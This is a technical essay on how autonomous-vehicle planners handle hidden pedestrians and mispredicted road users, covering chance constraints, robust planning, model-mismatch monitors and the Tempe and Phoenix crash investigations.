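Suppose there is 1 metre between the parked vehicle and the car's path. A pedestrian walking at 1.25 m/s takes 0.8 seconds to reach the path, which limits the car to 4.2 m/s, or about 9 mph. A child running at 3 m/s takes 0.33 seconds, which is less than the car's reaction time, so no speed is low enough. Worst-case planners therefore freeze beside parked cars unless they assume something about how people move. The formula leaves out people who run into the side of the car.

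*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, from July 2026, tries to keep the guarantee without making the car freeze. The planner, from KTH in Stockholm and the truck maker Traton, uses reachable sets to track every state a hidden road user could be in. If the car has just seen that a stretch of road is empty, anyone there now must have entered since. The planner then searches a tree of possible speeds. In the optimistic branch, visible road users move as predicted and nobody emerges. Other branches cover the possibility that someone appears, and the car must be able to avoid a collision in all of them.

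The guarantee assumes that the vehicle perfectly detects everything in view, and it covers hidden road users only if they follow the rules the designer writes down. Those rules determine whether it covers a child who runs out between two cars.

### When the probability is below the limit

A chance constraint has the opposite problem. The risk at a gap is the probability $p$ that someone steps out, multiplied by the probability $q(v)$ that the car then hits them:

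$$p \cdot q(v) \le \varepsilon$$

If $p$ is 0.5% and the limit on collision probability is 1%, the constraint holds even when the car is certain to hit anyone who appears, so it doesn't restrict the car's speed. If the estimate of $p$ rises to 2%, $q$ can be at most 50%, and the car suddenly has to slow down.

The result also depends on whether the planner limits the risk from each gap separately or from all the gaps together. In three seconds at 17 mph, a car covers 23 metres and passes about four gaps in a queue. If each gap has an independent 0.5% chance of producing a pedestrian, the chance that at least one does is about 2%. A joint constraint over three seconds would therefore slow the car, but a separate constraint on each gap would not.

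Lowering the limit helps only while $p$ stays above it. With a limit of one in a million and $p$ at 0.5%, the car must avoid nearly everyone who steps out. But on a quiet street, $p$ might itself be one in a million, and then the limit again doesn't restrict the car's speed. Such a small probability is also very difficult to estimate for one particular gap.

A penalty in the reward can fail in the same way. In Zhang's planner, the penalty for hitting a phantom is 10,000, a tenth of the penalty for hitting a real road user. At a 0.5% chance of collision, the expected penalty is 50. Braking at 1.5 m/s² for a single step incurs a penalty of 675 for discomfort alone, so it is not worthwhile unless it lowers the chance of collision by at least 6.75 percentage points.

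One response is to weight a collision by its impact speed. If someone steps out 6 metres ahead, the same delay and braking as before give these results:

| Speed before braking | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 14 mph | 0 mph |
| 15 mph | 6 mph |
| 17 mph | 12 mph |
| 20 mph | 17 mph |
| 25 mph | 24 mph |
| 30 mph | 30 mph |

At 30 mph the car reaches the pedestrian before it starts to brake. An ordinary chance constraint treats the collisions at 6 and 30 mph as equally bad. A planner could instead limit $p$ times the square of the impact speed, which is proportional to the impact energy. If this product may be at most 0.05, with speeds in metres per second, the car may approach at about 15 mph when $p$ is 0.5% and at about 24 mph when $p$ is 0.05%. The permitted speed now changes gradually with the estimate of $p$.

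Even with the weighting, this limit still allows any normal town speed when $p$ is 0.005%. It also limits an expected cost, so a very rare but deadly impact can count the same as a more frequent mild one. A designer could set separate risk limits, for example 1% for any contact and one in a million for an impact above 10 mph. Waymo makes a similar distinction when it tests the finished system, counting injury-causing collisions as well as all collisions.

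The other response is to require that the car can always stop in time, however unlikely it is that a pedestrian will step out. This protects the unlikely pedestrian, but applying it to every gap on every street would hold traffic to walking pace or less. A designer could apply the rule only in certain places, such as streets near schools at drop-off time, but would still have to decide which places to include. Limiting the rule this way seems the most defensible choice for a case like Santa Monica, where the danger was easy to foresee but nobody could have reliably estimated its probability.

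### Edging out for a better view

Waiting brought new evidence at the junction with the yielding and the aggressive driver, but it does not help with a parked van, because the view stays the same. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone is on the crosswalk behind the van and would be hit if the car drove through. Every fixed sequence of actions that passes the van exceeds a 1% limit on collision risk, now and at every later replan, so the car never passes it.

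A planner that accounts for the value of future observations can avoid getting stuck by planning to creep forward 2 metres, then continue if the crosswalk is empty and stop if it is not. The only risk in this plan comes from creeping forward, because the car commits to crossing only after it has observed the crosswalk.

Hubmann (2021), in *Belief State Planning for Autonomous Driving*, a thesis written with BMW, measured the benefit of simulating the car's field of view over the next six seconds at intersections with hidden vehicles. The planner represents all the vehicles that might be hidden in a lane by one phantom vehicle, which drives 30% faster than the speed limit. Hubmann compared it with a baseline planner that uses only the current view and with one that sees every vehicle, including the hidden ones.

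In the first scenario, a house blocks the view. The test covers an empty road and seven positions of a hidden vehicle, with 50 runs for each position. On the empty road, the baseline took 13.3 seconds to cross, Hubmann's planner 11.5 and the all-knowing planner 11.2. The averages over all eight cases were 14.2, 12.1 and 11.5 seconds. The baseline was therefore about 18% slower than Hubmann's planner, although the thesis states 30%. In one case the baseline was slightly faster.

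The benefit was smaller when a moving vehicle blocked the view, because it soon drove away. Hubmann's planner had a clear advantage in only one of the eight cases, with 12.2 seconds against 14.3.

In another scenario, the car got stuck because it could not see enough from its normal path to turn left. When Hubmann allowed sideways movement, the car shifted within its lane, saw past the obstruction and completed the turn. Hubmann added a separate reward for a larger field of view because the planner could not easily find this behaviour within the available computing time from the value of future observations alone.

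Moving sideways can also give the car more time to react. If the gap between a parked vehicle and the car's path is 2 metres instead of 1, a child running at 3 m/s takes 0.67 seconds to reach the path. The worst-case rule then allows the car to travel at 2.3 m/s, whereas with a 1-metre gap it doesn't allow the car to move.

However, a reward for looking can make the car prioritize uncertainty over danger. Chen and colleagues reward actions whose result is hard to predict, which they measure by the entropy of whether the pedestrian will be visible. The entropy is 1 bit if the probability of seeing the pedestrian is 50%, but only 0.045 bits if it is 0.5%. The car therefore has little incentive to check for an unlikely pedestrian, although missing that person could be fatal.

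Edging out takes time and exposes the car to collisions. Its front end may enter the crosswalk or the other lane before its sensors have a clear view, and moving away from parked cars can bring it closer to oncoming traffic. Its slow, uneven progress may also surprise the driver behind. The car can stop for someone who appears only if it is creeping slowly enough. Hubmann's planner does not guarantee a low enough speed, because it maximises average reward and its samples can miss an important event. Hubmann suggests adding constraints to the POMDP and formally checking each action before the car carries it out.

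Zhang's planner can sometimes check a blind corner without moving the car, by using the mirrors that some towns install there. If the car detects someone in the mirror, the phantom's probability of appearing rises, and if it detects nobody, the probability falls. When the detector is fully confident that nobody is there, the planner subtracts 99 percentage points, which removes almost any phantom. If the detector made that mistake about a child in a small, dirty mirror, the planner would stop allowing for the child.

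## Two crashes in which the vehicle's predictions were wrong

The girl in Santa Monica was out of sight until just before the collision. In Tempe in 2018 and in Phoenix in 2023, the sensors had the other road user in view, but the software predicted the wrong path. The official records don't show that either vehicle used a chance-constrained POMDP planner, but such a planner computes risk from the same kind of predictions. If its model gives little or no probability to what is actually happening, the computed risk can be too low.

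### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 45 mph with an operator behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified her and where it expected her to go:

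| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's lane |
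| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and the typical goal of its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was to continue along the lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the previous positions. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as static.

The software did not assign an explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk either. It could still use a pedestrian's speed to predict that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

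The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the system sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because it did not brake hard when braking could only soften an impact. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator being distracted by a phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed to it. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

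The wrong predictions used up more of the available time than the braking delay did. The system limited its braking to 7 m/s² and increased it by at most 5 m/s² per second. Within those limits, the SUV needed about 42 metres to stop, so it could have stopped if it had begun braking 2.2 seconds before impact. The radar had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, which was 3.4 seconds before braking had to begin. At 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres were left, and braking immediately within the same limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph.

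If a planner with a chance constraint had used these predictions unchanged, then until 1.2 seconds before impact it could have found a plan that no predicted path crossed. The computed risk would have been zero, so the plan would have satisfied a limit of one in a million as well as a limit of 1%.

Two assumptions behind the constraint would have failed. The motion model assigned no probability to a bicycle crossing in the middle of a block. The belief also has to contain everything relevant from the past, but the software discarded the object's past movement each time it changed the object's label. In a POMDP, class and speed are separate parts of the state, so the evidence that an object is moving sideways is kept even when it is unclear whether the object is a car or a bicycle.

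Uber's software had not included crossing mid-block as a possible goal, although operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the vehicles were driving themselves, and their training included dummies that stepped into the road. After the crash, Uber added that goal, kept an object's tracking history when its class changed, and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time. This shows that the fix works for this case, but not that the software can handle other behaviours its developers have not listed.

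### Phoenix, December 2023

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck was driving straight ahead in the shared center turn lane, with the pickup hanging at an angle into the lane to its right. A Waymo car coming from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

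Both collisions happened at low relative speed. Neither car had passengers, and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, which led the software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. The recall covered 444 vehicles, and Waymo updated the fleet between 20 December and 12 January.

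Neither account describes the path that the software predicted. The software may have expected the pickup to move in the direction its wheels or body pointed, and so to leave the lane. That rule works well for almost every vehicle on the road. In that case, a chance constraint would have failed because of the motion model. If every predicted path leads out of the lane, the computed risk of driving on is almost zero.

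Both cars ran the same software and met the same truck, so the first car's prediction error made the second car's far more likely. Had the errors been independent, two failures within minutes would have been very unlikely. The first collision was also strong evidence that the prediction was wrong, yet neither account mentions a warning to other cars in the area.

Waymo calls the configuration exceptionally rare, and by February 2024 its cars had driven more than 10 million miles without a driver. A designer who builds a list of behaviours from recorded traffic could easily leave out something this rare.

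### A driver the planner cannot learn about

At the invented junction, the planner considers only two types of driver, yielding and aggressive. Suppose 1% of drivers are a third type, who brakes for two steps and then accelerates, and the rest are split evenly between the two known types. The third type brakes with probability 0.9 in each of the first two steps and 0.05 in each later step. Crossing in front of such a driver ends in a collision half the time. After seeing a driver brake twice, the planner computes a collision risk of 0.51%, but the true risk is 1.73%.

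If the planner gives the third kind a prior probability of zero, it can't learn of such drivers by watching for longer. Suppose it sees the other car brake twice and then fail to brake twice. The third kind produces this sequence with probability 73%, a yielding driver with 2.6% and an aggressive one with 0.8%. Bayes' rule multiplies these figures by the prior probabilities:

| Prior for the third kind | Belief in the third kind afterwards |
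|---|---|
| 1% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 4% |
| 0 | 0 |

Zero times any likelihood is zero, so no evidence can change the last row. The planner instead assigns a probability of 0.76 to the driver yielding.

More evidence can strengthen a false belief. Suppose a driver brakes at random in half of all steps, which fits neither type in the planner's model. After 20 steps, ten of them with braking, the planner assigns a probability of 99.7% to the yielding type, because that type fits the observations slightly better than the aggressive one.

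*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) proves that a planner of this kind eventually predicts others correctly if each of them keeps one type, the true types are on the planner's list, and every listed type has a positive prior. It also shows that the planner may have no prediction if someone switches types. If one type always does A and the other always does B, a person who has done both has a likelihood of zero under each, so the belief is zero divided by zero.

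Adding the likelihoods of the separate steps instead of multiplying them avoids this, but can give wrong answers for people who don't switch. In one example, a player always does A, and the alternative type does A or B at random. The belief in the correct type settles at 2/3 instead of 1.

### How much a wrong driver model costs

Sunberg and Kochenderfer's early study, *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, simulates a car that has to move from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway within a kilometre. Other drivers differ in traits such as preferred speed and following distance. In one test, the planner kept its usual range for these traits while the real range was varied from one-fifth to twice that width.

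Performance fell significantly when the simulated drivers varied more than the planner assumed, but only slightly when they varied less. Sunberg and Kochenderfer therefore advise designers to assume too wide a range of driver behaviour rather than too narrow a range. Their simulator contains no collisions, and they count hard braking and very slow driving as unsafe. All the simulated drivers follow the same equations as the planner's model, so the test covers wrong settings in that model but not unknown kinds of behaviour.

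*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) simulates a car that meets someone crossing a road, who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. Once the estimated probability of either type drops below 20%, the car's safety filter stops preparing for what only that type can do, such as a rider's speed of up to 8 m/s. The simulated person has learned to move in ways that confuse the filter.

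In 475 of 20,000 trials (2.4%), the person did something that the filter had ruled out, and 338 of those trials (71%) became unsafe. Only 100 of the other 19,525 trials (0.5%) became unsafe, so the trials with a wrong inference made up 77% of the unsafe ones. These rates apply to an opponent trained to deceive, and ordinary pedestrians would probably cause fewer errors.

Other evidence comes from simulations in *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025), in which the predictor was calibrated on data that no longer matched current conditions. A planner that ignored the change had a collision rate of about 3.5%, compared with 0.3% for one that used wider margins and drove more conservatively.

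Standard benchmarks can understate the effect of wrong predictions. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) tested a planner on 1,118 scenes based on real traffic. The planner scored 92.84 when it assumed that everyone keeps a constant speed, and 93.80 with perfect predictions. These averages cover mostly ordinary scenes, so they are a poor measure of performance in rare ones. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) finds that classic driver models fit safe situations adequately but systematically underestimate rare, high-risk behaviour. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that learned driving models respond too late to the vehicle that matters in near-collisions, and that correcting their wrong predictions often produces a safe plan.

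Planners often overestimate risk too. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* cites several studies in which the vehicle was needlessly cautious and collided much less often than the planner's limit allowed. A low collision rate in ordinary tests therefore doesn't show that the risk estimates are right in the situations where they matter most.

### Reserving probability for the unknown

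The simplest remedy is to add an "unknown" driver to the list. The designer has to choose this driver's prior probability and behavior. At the junction, we can assume that it brakes in half of all steps and, as a worst case, that crossing in front of it always ends in a collision. With a prior of 1%, the computed risk after two sightings of braking is 1.28%, so the vehicle waits for a third, which lowers the risk to 0.81%. With a prior of 5%, the vehicle has to wait for six sightings.

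Waiting for a third sighting of braking also screens out most drivers who brake for two steps and then accelerate, because only 5% of them brake again. If they make up 1% of traffic, the true risk of crossing falls from 1.73% to about 0.4%. But the extra wait gives little protection against a driver who keeps braking until the ego vehicle sets off, like those outside the MIT planner's library. The designer could guard against such drivers by assuming that the unknown driver behaves exactly like a yielding one until then. Seeing the car brake would then not make the unknown driver less probable, and with a prior of 1% the ego vehicle would never cross.

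A more structured version divides everything other vehicles could physically do into ranges. *Robust Stochastic Bayesian Games for Behavior Space Coverage* (Bernhard and Knoll, 2020) does this for the gap another driver wants to leave at a crossing. The planner assigns a probability to each range and assumes the worst case within it. It had no collisions in 200 trials at a simulated crossing with eight other vehicles. With 16 ranges and a symmetric spread of behaviours, it succeeded as often as a planner that knew how the others would behave. With a single range, which is pure worst-case planning, the vehicle ran out of time in most trials.

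Performance declined with more than 16 ranges, which Bernhard and Knoll attribute to unstable beliefs. In a lane-change test, 256 ranges over two driver traits were no better than 16 over one. The simulated drivers also followed the formulas that the planner assumed, with settings it did not know. Ranges that covered every gap a driver might prefer at a crossing would not have covered a pickup that travels backwards at an angle.

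### Planning for a set of probabilities

A distributionally robust constraint doesn't trust a single estimate of the probabilities. The designer defines an ambiguity set $\mathcal{A}$, which contains every distribution close enough to the estimate, and the plan has to meet the risk limit for all of them:

$$\max_{p \in \mathcal{A}} P_p(\text{violation}) \le \varepsilon$$

The set should shrink as the data grow. Börve, Murgovski and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control*, calculate its size from the number of recorded decisions. In their simulation, two vehicles approach a crossing, and the human driver either brakes or drives on. The risk limit is 10%, and the vehicle carries out its plan without replanning:

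| Planner | Recorded decisions | Expected cost | Ego vehicle crosses first | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | – | 188.55 | 1.7% | 0% |
| Distributionally robust | 1,000 | 45.32 | 50.0% | about 0% |
| Distributionally robust | 1 million | 30.50 | 50.3% | 0.12% |
| Distributionally robust | 1 billion | 24.36 | 55.9% | 1.22% |
| True probabilities known | – | 18.85 | 58.8% | 2.92% |

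The robust planner is far more efficient than the worst-case planner, but it needs a lot of data. Even with a billion recorded decisions, its cost is 29% higher than that of a planner given the true probabilities.

The formal guarantee is weaker than the results suggest. If the designer allows a 5% chance that the learning bound fails, the formula guarantees only that the set contains the true probabilities in at least 67% of cases with a million decisions and at least 90% with a billion. With 1,000 decisions, the bound falls outside the range for which the method defines the set.

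The set also doesn't solve the problem of a zero prior. Börve and colleagues measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(p \,\|\, \hat p) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{\hat p(y)}$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimate. If $\hat p$ gives a decision a probability of zero and $p$ gives it any positive probability, the divergence is infinite. No set of finite size then contains $p$, however cautious the designer is. The method assumes that the list of decisions is complete and that the planner knows how a driver carries out each one.

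With other measures of distance, the set can include new outcomes, but these can raise the worst-case risk enough to stop the vehicle from crossing. Suppose the vehicle at the junction has observed braking twice, and the set allows 2% of the probability to move from the yielding to the aggressive driver. The worst-case risk rises from 0.51% to 0.79%, and the vehicle can still cross. If the 2% can instead move to a driver who is certain to cause a collision, the risk rises to 2.5% and the vehicle can't cross. It could cross only if the designer allowed less than 0.5% to move.

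Wasserstein sets are defined by how far probability has to move between outcomes, so they cover behaviour near a predicted path even if the estimate gives it no probability. According to *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026), sampling-based planners that use these sets generally treat their size as a tuning parameter instead of computing a size that is sure to contain the true distribution.

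### Noticing that the model is wrong

A monitor can compare what others do with what the model predicted. Some predictors adjust their own confidence with a number $\beta$, which Li's formula for driver behaviour lacks:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

The predictor assigns most of the probability to the best action for a person's presumed goal when $\beta$ is high, and equal probability to every action when $\beta$ is zero. If someone's actions don't fit the model, the estimate of $\beta$ falls and the predictions spread out.

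*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) tested this with a person who walked to two goals in the robot's model and then to a third that was not in it. The robot kept about the same minimum distance from the person as it did with $\beta$ fixed at a high or low value, but it finished several seconds sooner.

Such a monitor takes time to react, and *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) shows how to calculate the delay. At the junction, the delay can be longer than the crossing. Suppose the vehicle sets off after seeing the other car brake twice, and an alarm sounds when the other car's behaviour has a probability below 5% under the model. One step without braking has a probability of 21%, two in a row 5.2% and three 1.9%. The alarm therefore sounds after the third step, when the crossing is over. If it sounded after one step without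 braking, it would give a false alarm in about a fifth of crossings with ordinary drivers.

False alarms are also a problem, as the one-second delay in Tempe shows. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) penalises a monitor for both missed errors and false alarms, because a good monitor should make the system safer without making it less available.

Hu avoids some of the delay by using a trained classifier to estimate, before the encounter begins, whether the car's inference will be reliable in the current situation. The filter takes over only if the classifier predicts that it will. This cut unsafe trials from 438 to 107 in 20,000, but it meant rejecting 4.67% of situations. Inference was still wrong in 101 of the 107 remaining failures. The classifier was also trained on simulated encounters with the same kinds of people, so it may not recognise a situation that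 is new to both the car and the simulator.

After a rejection, the car has to hand control to a human or switch to a more cautious filter. A driverless car can only switch, and only if such a filter exists for that situation. In Phoenix, staying behind the pickup would probably have been enough, and because the pickup stayed at the same odd angle, a monitor would have had time to detect it.
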